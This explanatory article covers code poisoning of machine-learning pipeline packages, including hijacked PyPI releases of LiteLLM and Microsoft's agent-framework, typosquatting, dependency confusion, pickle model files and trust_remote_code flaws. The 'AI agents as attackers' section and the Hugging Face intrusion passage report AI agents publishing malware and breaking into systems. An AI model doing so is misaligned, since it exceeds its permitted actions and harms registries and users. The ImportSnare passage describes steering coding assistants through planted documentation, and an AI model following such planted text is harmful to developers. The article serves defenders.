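# Code poisoning through tampered machine-learning pipeline packages

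## What a pipeline package does and what it means to poison its code

Generative models are AI systems that can, for example, draw a picture from a written description or answer a question in prose. Running one involves a file of weights, the numbers learned in training, and a pipeline package, the ordinary software that loads the weights and carries out every step from the user's prompt to the finished image or text.

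Code poisoning means tampering with the code that trains or runs a model, without changing the model's training data or weights. Someone who installs a tampered pipeline package can download genuine weights from the model's developer, type an ordinary prompt, and still receive an image that an attacker chose, or have the passwords on their machine stolen. Defences for image models mostly assume that the software is trustworthy. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack on the random numbers inside image pipelines, points out that prompt filters and output checks both rely on this assumption.

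### One request, from prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model, is a convenient example because Hugging Face documents each step of Diffusers, its pipeline package for such models. The company's guide *Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers* rewrites the pipeline as a short script that calls three separately trained networks in turn.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a list of whole numbers, one per token. The tokenizer is code with a fixed vocabulary. The text encoder, a trained network of about 123 million weights, then turns the list into embeddings, which are rows of numbers that represent the prompt in a form the image network can use. The pipeline also encodes an empty prompt for use during denoising.

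The package next generates the latent noise, the random numbers from which the image starts. It gets them from PyTorch, the numerical library beneath it, which uses a pseudo-random number generator (PRNG), an algorithm that turns a starting value, the seed, into random-looking numbers and always produces the same numbers from the same seed. The model works on a compressed version of the picture, with each side divided by eight, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels starts from 4 × 64 × 64, or 16,384, numbers. Generating the noise doesn't use the model's weights. Users sometimes want a repeatable picture, and an earlier edition of Hugging Face's *Text-to-image* describes how to get one by supplying either a generator or ready-made noise. A pipeline can therefore start from the same noise twice and still be working correctly.

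Then the pipeline removes the noise bit by bit. At each step the denoiser, a network of about 860 million weights, receives the current latents, the step number and the embeddings, and returns an estimate of the noise. A scheduler takes that estimate and returns slightly cleaner latents, which go back into the denoiser, 50 times over by default. The scheduler has no trainable weights; it is a recipe in code. So is the arithmetic that makes the picture follow the prompt. The denoiser makes one estimate with the user's prompt and one with the empty prompt, and the package combines them:

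estimate = empty + *s* × (prompted − empty)

The number *s*, the guidance scale, is 7.5 by default. One line of the package thus determines how much the user's words count.

An image decoder, the last of the three networks, turns the clean latents into pixels, which the code rescales to the range of an ordinary image file. Finally, the safety checker receives features of the finished image and returns a true-or-false flag for "not safe for work" content. The pipeline passes this flag to the caller along with the picture, according to the current edition of Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*. According to model-card text that the contributor natolambert proposed in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, the checker compares the image with a hard-coded list of concepts, each with a hand-set weight. The list is deliberately hidden to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

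The text encoder, the denoiser, the decoder and the checker's classifier are trained networks. Code carries every value from one to the next and can change any value while the networks stay exactly as their developer released them. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* lists the same parts for newer models, including some that use a transformer as the denoiser and some that make video instead of still images.

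A text model has fewer stages. The package first puts the user's message into a chat template, which uses markers and fixed text to separate the user's words from the developer's instructions. A tokenizer then turns the result into numbers, and the network returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Sampling code converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token using a PRNG, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Here too the weights determine only the scores, while code applies the template and draws the token.

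### What installing and importing set in motion

Programmers write most of this software in Python and publish it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry. The usual installer, pip, downloads a package and its dependencies. pip's *Secure installs* states that by default pip does not check for remote tampering, and that installation involves running arbitrary code from the downloaded packages.

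How much code runs during installation depends on the package's format. A source package may include a setup script, which pip runs once to find the package's dependencies and again to build an installable version. A wheel, the pre-built format, needs only unpacking and copying into place, so none of its code can run during installation, though it can run once the package is imported. *Use “pip install” safely* gives the lack of code execution during installation as its main reason for preferring wheels.

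When a program imports a Python package, Python executes the package's initialisation file, which can contain the same code as any other Python file, according to Python's *The import system*. Code that runs at this point, before the user calls any function, is called import-time code. A programmer who wants only one small tool from a package therefore still runs whatever its publisher put in that file. Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, lets programmers mark an import as lazy, so that Python loads the package only when it is first used. Python's release notes present this as a way to make programs start faster. It also delays the import-time code in a tampered package, or prevents it from running if the program never uses the package.

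An installed package can also run code without being imported. It can place a small configuration file, with the extension .pth, in Python's library folder, and each time Python starts, it executes any line in that file that begins with the word "import". *Event Triggered Execution*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, lists this as a way for intruders to keep access to a machine. *Development log*, the diary of a contributor to Python, records that a malicious version of LiteLLM, a package for calling language models, used such a file in March 2026. Python 3.15 deprecates these lines in favour of a separate file type that names a specific function to call. Warsaw (2026), in *PEP 829*, the proposal behind the change, expects it to make start-up code easier to audit but concedes that a malicious package can still run code this way. The contributor had opposed removing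 .pth files altogether because that would break a lot of existing software and, in their view, do little for security. The view about security seems right for pipeline packages, because a user who installs one nearly always imports it soon afterwards.

### Why one package can change another

Imported code runs inside the user's program with the user's permissions. It can open any file and connect to any address that the user can, because the operating system does not distinguish between the program and the packages in it. An attacker used this access in 2022, when a compromised dependency of PyTorch carried code that could send sensitive data off users' machines.

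Python also does not isolate packages from one another. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, contrast it with languages that offer compartments or checks against modification, and attribute the danger to the memory that all packages in a program share. Python keeps one copy of each imported module and gives it to every part of the program that asks for it. Any other code in the program can make a function's name in that copy refer to a different function, and every caller then gets the substitute.

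Run-time function replacement swaps one library function for another while the program runs. It leaves the library's files unchanged, so comparing them with the official release reveals no difference. Programmers also use it legitimately, for instance to replace a slow component during testing. Gao and colleagues demonstrated the principle with a harmless change. A separate dependency set PyTorch's stored value of pi to 3.0, and the main program then got 3.0 whenever it looked up the constant, even though it had imported PyTorch directly. The researchers also showed that the program is more exposed once it calls a function from the bad package, because that function can alter the caller's local variables, including ones the caller never passed to it.

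An attacker can therefore poison an image pipeline by tampering with a package other than Diffusers. You et al. replaced the PyTorch function that draws normally distributed random numbers, and the pipeline called the replacement by the function's usual name.

The code that a user has to trust includes every package that the pipeline imports, and every package that those packages import. Gao and colleagues (2025) counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for transformers, Hugging Face's library for language and other models, and 14 for requests, a common tool for fetching web pages. They also compared packages from the fifty most popular machine-learning projects on GitHub with packages from the fifty most popular Linux projects, and no package from a Linux project had more than 150 dependencies. The figures for transformers and requests include packages that only the library's own developers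 need, such as those for testing, so someone who only installs transformers takes on fewer than 305. The count also treats a tiny utility and a huge framework alike. It still fairly indicates how many separate places an attacker could start from, and the difference between transformers and requests is roughly twentyfold, so even a large correction would leave a gap.

### Code poisoning and its neighbours

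*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) introduced "code poisoning" as a way to plant hidden behaviour in a model through its training code. The term applies equally to code that runs a finished model. Code poisoning differs from better-known attacks in what the attacker has to control.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Where the change ends up |
|---|---|---|
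| Data poisoning | Some of the examples on which a developer trains the model | In the weights |
| Weight backdoor | The training run, or the finished weights before the victim loads them | In the weights |
| Prompt injection | Some of the text that the model reads | In the input |
| Code poisoning, training | Code that the developer runs during training | In the weights, by way of the code |
| Code poisoning, pipeline | Code that the victim runs alongside the finished model | In the running software |

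Poisoning the training code can leave a model in the same state as planting a backdoor in its weights, but the attacker has less information to work with. Someone who plants a backdoor directly can usually inspect the model, test whether the backdoor works and adjust it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call their code-poisoning attack blind because the attacker never observes the training data, the training run or the resulting model, and must write code that works whatever they turn out to be. Data poisoning fails when the developer generates the data internally or guards it well, but such a developer may still import a few hundred outside packages.

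Prompt injection is easier to confuse with a poisoned pipeline, because a tampered package can add text to a prompt after the user has typed it. In both cases the model receives hostile text. But someone who injects a prompt must get that text into a web page, document or message that the model will process, whereas a tampered package's code adds it on the victim's own machine.

In the threat model for a poisoned pipeline, the attacker publishes code, the victim runs it with genuine weights, and the attacker may never see the prompt. In the attack by You et al., the attacker gets code into the victim's environment through a malicious package, a tampered container image (a ready-made bundle of software) or a script in a model repository, and has no access to weights or training data. The victim runs an ordinary Stable Diffusion pipeline with any prompt and any supported settings. One version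 of the attack requires the attacker to guess the prompt in advance; the other does not, but gives the attacker much less control over the picture.

An attacker who cannot see the prompt can still make the attack depend on it, because the poisoned code runs where the prompt is and can follow a rule such as "act only when this word occurs". However, the attacker must choose the rule before publishing the package, and will not learn whether it was ever triggered unless the code can send information back from the victim's machine.

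Opening such a channel risks detection, because conventional security tools look for unexpected network traffic. Gao and colleagues therefore assume that the victim is already on guard for ordinary malware, and that the attacker makes no suspicious system calls, sends nothing out and interferes only with the model's behaviour. The attacker chooses these limits, since the same import would also have allowed theft of files. An attacker who wants credentials has no reason to tamper with the images. Both kinds of attack require somebody to install the package first, and You and colleagues admit that this access is harder to get than the access needed for a purely remote attack.

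## How tampered packages reach users through package registries

When a programmer runs "pip install" with a package name, pip looks the name up on PyPI and normally fetches the newest release unless the programmer specifies a version. An attacker can exploit this through package confusion, where the user requests a package by the wrong name or from the wrong source. An attacker can also hijack a release, so that a user who requests the right name from the right source still receives the attacker's files.

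Most malware on PyPI relies on confusing users, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), an account of attacks on two popular packages. Attackers usually publish the malware as a new project, and either give it a name close to a well-known one or plan to persuade people to install it. Users create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, and the registry relies partly on outside security researchers to scan them and report malicious ones.

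### Near-identical and borrowed names

Typosquatting exploits mistyped or misremembered package names. An attacker registers a misspelling of a genuine package's name, such as one with a missing hyphen or two swapped letters, and users who make that mistake install the attacker's package. It can be a complete copy of the genuine package with a few lines added, so the user's program works and nothing draws attention to the mistake.

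An attacker can also invent a name that sounds official, because PyPI lets anyone register an unused name. The user spells the name correctly but wrongly takes it as evidence of who published the package.

On 19 May 2025, somebody uploaded three packages that posed as a toolkit for Alibaba's AI Labs: aliyun-ai-labs-snippets-sdk, ai-labs-snippets-sdk and aliyun-ai-labs-sdk. ReversingLabs, the security company that found them, reported that they had no connection to AI Labs and contained no working toolkit. A developer who tried to use one would soon have noticed that the toolkit was missing, but only after the malicious code had run. The packages stayed online for less than 24 hours and were downloaded about 1,600 times, mostly from the one available longest. The number of victims was probably lower, because mirrors and security scanners download new packages automatically.

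ReversingLabs could not tell why anyone would have chosen these packages, and suspected that the attacker also promoted them through phishing messages. The malware read the name of the victim's organisation from the settings of AliMeeting, a video-conferencing program popular in China, so the intended victims were probably Chinese developers. In two of the packages, the attacker hid the malicious code in a PyTorch model file. These files use pickle, a storage format that can run code when a file is loaded. ReversingLabs thinks the attacker hid the code there because security tools had only begun to inspect model files.

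### The right name from the wrong place

Many organisations keep private packages on an internal index and let pip search that index and PyPI together. pip gives neither source priority and generally installs the highest version it finds. In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a package on PyPI with the same name as a private one and a higher version number, so pip installs the attacker's package. In *Dependency Confusion*, Birsan (2021) describes using this method to run harmless test code inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft. The vulnerability comes from how pip was configured, which the person running the install command may know nothing about.

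In 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds (test versions released daily) needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own index. An attacker uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, and Linux users who installed a nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's copy. According to PyTorch's notice about the incident, the malicious code read SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and up to a thousand files from the user's home directory. It ran only if a program imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default.

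Attackers can use source repositories and container images in a similar way. Anyone can copy, or fork, a public project on GitHub, a site that hosts source code, and publish an altered version under a different account. They can also publish a container image, such as a Docker image, whose name is their own account name followed by a familiar project's name. In both cases, users can be fooled if they check the project's name but not the account's.

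### Names that coding assistants supply

Programmers increasingly let AI models write their import lines, and the models sometimes name packages that don't exist. If an attacker has already registered one of those names, a programmer who installs the package without checking who published it gets the attacker's code.

Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models name packages that do not exist in their USENIX Security paper, *We Have a Package for You!* They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by openly available models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

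An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if it comes up again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared in all ten runs, and in 39% it never reappeared. An attacker could therefore prompt a popular model, collect the names it repeats and register them. The researchers did not measure how many programmers would install the resulting packages.

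These percentages come from old models, such as GPT-4 and CodeLlama, and should not be applied to the assistants of late 2026. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) found that models with higher scores on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, tended to invent fewer packages. The rate has therefore probably fallen since then, but this finding doesn't show by how much. Current assistants can also look a name up before installing it. This catches names that nobody has registered, but if an attacker has registered the name, the lookup finds a package and seems to confirm the suggestion.

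An attacker can also choose a package's name and get the assistant to recommend it. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) shows how this works on assistants that search a collection of programming manuals before writing code. The attacker adds altered manual pages to the collection, each recommending a malicious package with a plausible name, such as matplotlib_safe in place of matplotlib, a common charting library.

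The attack works only if the search system returns the page and the model then adopts the package. The researchers therefore added two pieces of text to the page. One, found by automated search, moves the page up the search results, and the other, phrased as a suggestion in several languages, leads the model to adopt the package. They tested the method on Python, Rust and JavaScript. It succeeded more than half the time for popular libraries, including matplotlib and seaborn, and could still work when only 0.01% of the collection was poisoned.

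The low proportion matters because assistants often search public documentation, where an attacker might be able to place a few pages but not thousands. The attacker must still get those pages into the collection, and a developer or automated agent must install what the assistant recommends. A 50% success rate for the recommendation is therefore an upper limit on how often this attack would compromise a machine in the same setting.

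### Hijacked releases

Users can install a hijacked release without making any mistake, because the package name and source are both correct. PyPI describes two ways attackers gain the ability to publish one. They break into a project through a weak repository, release process or login, or they steal a publishing token (a long-lived password for uploads) from a developer's machine. Each hijacked release can in turn collect tokens for other packages.

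Tampered versions of LiteLLM have reached users through a package registry twice. The package lets a program call models from many companies through one interface. It doesn't have to load any weights itself, but it handles prompts, replies and the API keys to which the calls are billed. Many teams run it as a gateway shared by all their applications, so Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, considers it the place where an organisation keeps its most valuable AI keys.

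On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the Python package registry. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran as part of its automated build. Attackers had compromised Trivy five days earlier. The compromised scanner had exposed a token, which the attackers apparently used to upload their versions straight to PyPI. They did not change LiteLLM's source repository, so a user who read the code on GitHub would not have found the malicious code. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) follows the same campaign from Trivy through packages on the JavaScript registry npm and another security tool to LiteLLM, and then on 27 March to the Python package telnyx.

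The malicious code in version 1.82.7 was in the file for LiteLLM's gateway and ran only on import. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file, which Python processes every time it starts. Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026) pointed out that installing this version was enough to set off the theft. Because of a programming error by the attackers, the code kept starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) credits the discovery to those crashes.

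Thirteen users reported the LiteLLM package to PyPI, the first of them 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI quarantined the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM puts the exposure at "about 40 minutes", but PyPI's figure seems more reliable because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself, and LiteLLM's notice is addressed to anyone who installed the package within a window of more than five hours. The telnyx package was exposed for longer, 3 hours and 42 minutes, even though reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine.

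During the attack users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI used this number to estimate how many installations simply take the newest release. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute, and the exposure lasted 152 minutes:

119,000 ÷ (1,700 × 152) ≈ 0.46

PyPI's estimate of 40 to 50% suggests that nearly half of all installations had no fixed version and would accept whatever version the project's account published next. The estimate assumes that demand was average during the attack. The 119,000 downloads include repeated installations by automated build systems, so they are not a count of victims.

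Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because its build specified exact versions. Other people installed LiteLLM without choosing it, because an agent framework or another package they used depended on it and accepted any version. Specifying an exact version gave incomplete protection, since a publisher could add new files to an old release. In July 2026 PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. Seth Larson of PyPI, whom Willison quotes, knew of no attacker who had added files to an old release.

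TeamPCP, the group behind the March campaign, attacked another AI package in May. It published a backdoored version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the package for calling the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack explains that Mistral had never released a version with that number. The malware ran when a program imported mistralai. LiteLLM's users were safe because LiteLLM calls Mistral's models directly over the web, without the package. The wider attack, which researchers at Aikido Security discovered on 11 May, included malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm but only two on PyPI.

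### LiteLLM's second hijacking

On 21 October 2026, the attackers used LiteLLM's own release process, which they had bypassed in March, to release a malicious version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM acknowledged that its pipeline "built, signed and published" this version. Jensen and Wang (2026) reconstruct how this happened in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

On 27 May, a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key to a system that the company used to run coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the system and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed a token to propose code changes, but this one belonged to the owner of the company's whole GitHub organisation, and no one had limited its permissions. It also let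 the attacker skip two-factor authentication, because GitHub issues such tokens after the user has passed that check.

With the owner's access, the attacker ran automated jobs that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker then tried to get a change approved through the normal process in the repository that controls releases, but failed because few people could approve one. So the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code.

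LiteLLM also normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker had tokens from two engineers. Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway, and think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious traces in the logs.

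The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI stopped distributing it by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to that registry. If users installed LiteLLM at the same rate as in March, and the same share took the newest version, the PyPI release would have had about 80,000 downloads in its 103 minutes. This estimate is rough because the first attack may have persuaded many users to pin the version they install.

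Docker users, who had been safe in March, were exposed this time. A Docker tag is a label that a publisher can move from one image to another. Cornelißen lists four tags that pointed to malicious images, including "latest" and "main-stable". Users could therefore receive a malicious image even if they correctly requested the stable one from the official account.

### Microsoft's Agent Framework

Four weeks later, attackers hijacked agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building AI agents. According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), version 1.26.1 appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026, version 1.26.2 followed at 21:08, and both were gone by about 21:30, about 55 minutes after the first upload. Like LiteLLM 1.82.8 and 1.107.0, they used .pth files to start the theft.

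Microsoft has confirmed that somebody uploaded the versions without authorisation. Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, does not explain how this happened, but states that the malicious code was in the published packages and not in the source repository, which Microsoft took offline as a precaution. Read noticed that the project had no record of a version 1.26.1, and that the release lacked the source package that Microsoft normally publishes alongside the pre-built one. Both suggest a direct upload, as in LiteLLM's March case. Earlier in the year, attackers had used a stolen PyPI token to compromise another Microsoft package, durabletask, but Read found no link between the incidents.

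The damage was probably much smaller than at LiteLLM. The package has about 41,000 downloads a week, which comes to about 220 in 55 minutes even if every user took the newest version. The malware sent the stolen data to a free public service for inspecting web requests, and Read established that this service received at most 50 requests. A single request could still contain working credentials for an organisation's cloud accounts, so Taylor advises anyone who installed either version to replace every credential the program could reach and rebuild the machine from a clean image. Removing the package from PyPI does not delete copies that users have already downloaded.

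### AI agents as attackers

AI systems have also attacked registries themselves. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI and compromised a security vendor. Anthropic investigated and attributed the model's actions to biased reasoning and recklessness (Gooding, *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack*, 10 September 2026). Willison also drew attention to a report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, in May and that the attack had not been publicly disclosed.

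Both cases matter for the threat model because accounts of registry attacks usually assume a criminal who wants credentials or money. A defender can guess from that motive which packages the attacker will target and what the malware will do. The guess is less reliable when the attacker is an agent that has gone wrong while doing another task.

### What the attackers took

The four incidents with the fullest public accounts all involved theft, though the amount taken differed greatly.

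| Incident | What the code collected | Where it sent the data |
|---|---|---|
| False Alibaba toolkit, May 2025 | User name, network address, organisation's name, settings file of the version-control program Git | A server that the attacker controlled |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Environment variables (settings that often hold passwords and keys), SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords | A web address resembling LiteLLM's |
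| LiteLLM, October 2026 | SSH keys, cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools, model providers' keys from the gateway's database | Another address resembling LiteLLM's |
| Agent Framework, November 2026 | Environment variables, including those of other running programs, Azure cloud tokens, Hugging Face tokens, credential files | A public service for inspecting web requests |

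The false Alibaba toolkit gathered information mostly useful for preparing a later attack, while the other three took credentials that attackers could use immediately. AI keys were among the main targets in October. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) lists them alongside cloud credentials and developers' secrets, and Jensen and Wang found that the intruder in LiteLLM's internal systems had looked mainly for keys to model providers.

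Attackers have also tampered with packages for reasons other than theft. In December 2024 attackers hijacked ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in images, in an attack that PyPI later analysed. The malicious versions installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers.

Investigators did not report that the code changed a generative model's output in any of these incidents. The attackers had the access needed to do so, especially in October. Besides the credential stealer, version 1.107.0 contained a backdoor. Singh (2026) reports in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that this backdoor ran every time Python started. LiteLLM's maintainers describe tools for running more code remotely. An intruder with such tools on a gateway could have rewritten the prompts sent to a model or the replies it returned.

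The lack of reported cases does not rule out that somebody has already tampered with a model's outputs and gone unnoticed. Victims noticed the March release when their machines crashed, and investigators can recognise a credential stealer by the files it reads and the address it contacts. A package that altered one picture in a thousand and sent nothing out would leave neither sign. Still, the main reason for the lack of reported cases is probably that attackers prefer credentials, which they can sell or use at once.

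## Code that arrives with a downloaded model

Someone can install genuine copies of every package and still run an attacker's code by loading a model. Most people get models from a hub, a website where anyone can publish models and datasets. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2.1 million models on Hugging Face, the largest hub. Each model has a repository, a folder of files with a recorded history. Calling the function `from_pretrained` once downloads the files and assembles a working model.

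Many of those files hold only numbers or settings, but others hold Python code, or instructions that amount to code. The pipeline package runs these with the user's permissions before the model produces any output. Whoever wrote them then has the same access as someone who wrote a malicious package.

### Files that run when opened

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a pickle file is a small program that Python runs to rebuild the saved object whenever somebody loads the file. The program can import modules and call functions, because rebuilding an arbitrary object may require both. It can also call a function that opens a connection to an attacker's server. The fake Alibaba toolkit hid its malware in a pickle file.

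PyTorch's traditional model files contain pickle files. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) surveyed Hugging Face in July 2024 and found that pickle-based formats made up about 55% of the model formats it counted. Keras, another neural-network library, had a similar weakness on a smaller scale. Its Lambda layers let a developer store a custom Python function inside the model file, and an attacker could store a harmful one.

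PyTorch now loads only weights by default. If a user turns pickle loading back on, PyTorch restricts the file to a list of approved functions.

### What safetensors prevents and leaves open

Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to store weights without any instructions. In the layout described in Docs.rs' *safetensors*, the first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header, written in the plain-text format JSON, lists each array of weights with its number type, shape and position in the file, and may include free text. Everything after the header is raw numbers. A program that reads the file copies those numbers into memory and does not need to call any function named in the file. PyTorch's *Safetensors* adds that a 100 MB limit on the header stops a malformed file from exhausting the machine's memory.

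Trail of Bits (2023), a security company, audited the safetensors library and found errors, including a missing check that the listed positions fitted the size of the data. It also found that the tool for converting PyTorch models to safetensors could run arbitrary code. A conversion tool must read the old file before writing the new one, so whoever converts an untrusted pickle file takes on the risk that later users avoid.

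The format controls only how a program reads the weights, so a backdoored model is still backdoored after conversion. The format also doesn't cover the rest of the repository, which may include Python files, settings, or a chat template that alters the prompt.

Even a model's settings can run code if a library handles them carelessly. Unit 42 found this flaw in NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS and FlexTok, which researchers at Apple and a Swiss university created. All three libraries passed settings from the model's files to Hydra, a tool that builds software components from a written configuration. The developers expected each setting to name a component of their own library, but Hydra would call any Python function named there. An attacker could therefore put the name of a dangerous function in the settings, and the library would run it. Uni2TS and FlexTok were vulnerable even though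 they worked only with safetensors files.

The developers of all three libraries fixed the problem in 2025 by restricting what the settings may name. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks that exploited the problem. It counted more than a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face rely on, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. Those that use Hydra are not necessarily vulnerable, but someone would have to examine each one to find out.

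### Custom code and the setting that permits it

Hubs allow code because some models don't work without it. Siddiq and colleagues explain that early neural networks combined standard layers, so a configuration file was enough to describe them. A model with a new kind of attention mechanism also needs Python code that specifies how to apply its weights. If the developer didn't supply that code, every user would have to write it themselves.

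In Diffusers, the code can be a custom pipeline class. The repository's configuration names a Python file, and Diffusers uses the class in that file instead of one of its own pipelines. That class then generates the image from the prompt, so its author can change the noise, the guidance or the safety check, as well as steal files.

Datasets can include code too, such as a loading script, which is a Python file that converts data from an unusual format. In 2024, Hugging Face's datasets library ran these scripts by default when a user loaded a dataset. Zhao and colleagues reported that the company planned to require explicit permission before running them, starting with its next major release.

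A malicious dataset also gave an intruder a way into Hugging Face itself in July 2026. According to the company's account, summarised in *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), the dataset exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing system to run code. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it was evaluating with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had changed any public models, datasets or packages.

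The trust_remote_code setting, which is off by default, is supposed to give users control over custom code. When a repository needs its own code, Diffusers stops with an error message that identifies the file and links to it, with instructions to turn the setting on. The code should run only after the user has had a chance to read it. The setting does not restrict what the code can do once it runs.

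Developers mostly turn the setting on because the model won't load otherwise, and the error message shows what to type. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 relevant posts from forums, code-hosting sites and Stack Overflow. Some developers believed that the setting only allowed the library to read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning a revision, which means requesting one fixed version of a repository. Some refused to use it and instead copied the model's code by hand or altered the library. People who post about a setting have usually had trouble with it, so the posts show that these misunderstandings exist but not how common they are.

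### FaceHugger

On 27 July 2026, Zaban and Shani, researchers at the security company Zafran, disclosed a set of flaws in Diffusers that they called FaceHugger. The flaws let a repository run code on a user's machine even when trust_remote_code was off. Diffusers had about seven million downloads a month at the time.

The flaws came from the order of steps in Diffusers. While downloading a model, it read the configuration, checked whether the repository contained custom code, and stopped if it found any that the user had not allowed. Later, while assembling the pipeline, it read the configuration again from the downloaded files and imported any custom code it found, without repeating the check. Code could therefore run whenever the import step found something that the check had missed.

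A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw occurs when a program checks something before using it, but the thing may change in between, or the program may use something other than what it checked. Diffusers had several such flaws, recorded in three entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

| Entry | Gap between the check and the use | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | The check and the import step used different rules to recognise custom code | 8.8 |
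| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers fetched the configuration and the remaining files in separate requests, and the repository could change between them | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | The check looked in the wrong repository when the model and its pipeline came from different ones, and did not run at all for a model already on disk | 8.8 |

CVE-2026-45804 would have been the hardest to exploit. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the requests, while OSV's advisory *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) gives about half a second. An attacker could not time a change for a particular victim, but the owner of a popular repository could change it repeatedly and catch a small share of the people downloading it. Users who requested a specific version of the repository were safe from this flaw, because both requests then returned the same version. Users who loaded a model from their own disk were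 also safe from it, but they were exposed to CVE-2026-44513.

All three entries affect every version of Diffusers before 0.38.0, which fixes them. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-44513, explains that Hugging Face moved the check to the function that all custom code must pass through when Diffusers loads it. This is a better fix than closing each gap separately, because the check now runs at the point of use.

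Version 0.38.0 came out on 30 April 2026, almost three months before Zaban and Shani published their full account, so anyone who updated promptly was already protected. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists only proof-of-concept exploitation of that flaw in its assessment, included in GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026).

### Related flaws in Transformers

Hugging Face's Transformers library also uses the trust_remote_code setting and has had similar problems. In CVE-2026-4372, the library copied almost every field of a downloaded configuration file into its internal settings. One of those fields could specify a repository from which to fetch a kernel, which is code that speeds up the model's calculations. An attacker could use that field to make Transformers download and import code that trust_remote_code did not cover.

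Sources disagree about which versions this affects. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0, the release that fixed the flaw. Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, says in *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* that it affects only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the user has also installed the optional kernels package. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code to a specific change released in August 2025.

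According to Pluto Security, users downloaded the vulnerable versions about 232 million times in the 187 days before the fix, but the kernels package only about 1.7 million times. The number of exposed installations was probably much closer to the smaller figure, and an exposed user still had to load a malicious model.

The fix came out on 4 March 2026, with one line in the release notes among routine repairs. The CVE entry followed 81 days later. Vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months after the fix, perhaps because few users had reason to think the update was urgent.

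The US government's vulnerability database, NVD, describes CVE-2026-5241 as a flaw in how Transformers 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. The library read the value of trust_remote_code from the downloaded configuration and used it in place of the user's choice. An attacker could therefore grant permission to run remote code when the user had refused it.

Zaban and Shani found another flaw that affects people who have turned the setting on. Transformers could check one version of a repository and then fetch its code from a newer one, so a user who had approved harmless code might run different code. The library prints a warning when this happens but runs the code anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem.

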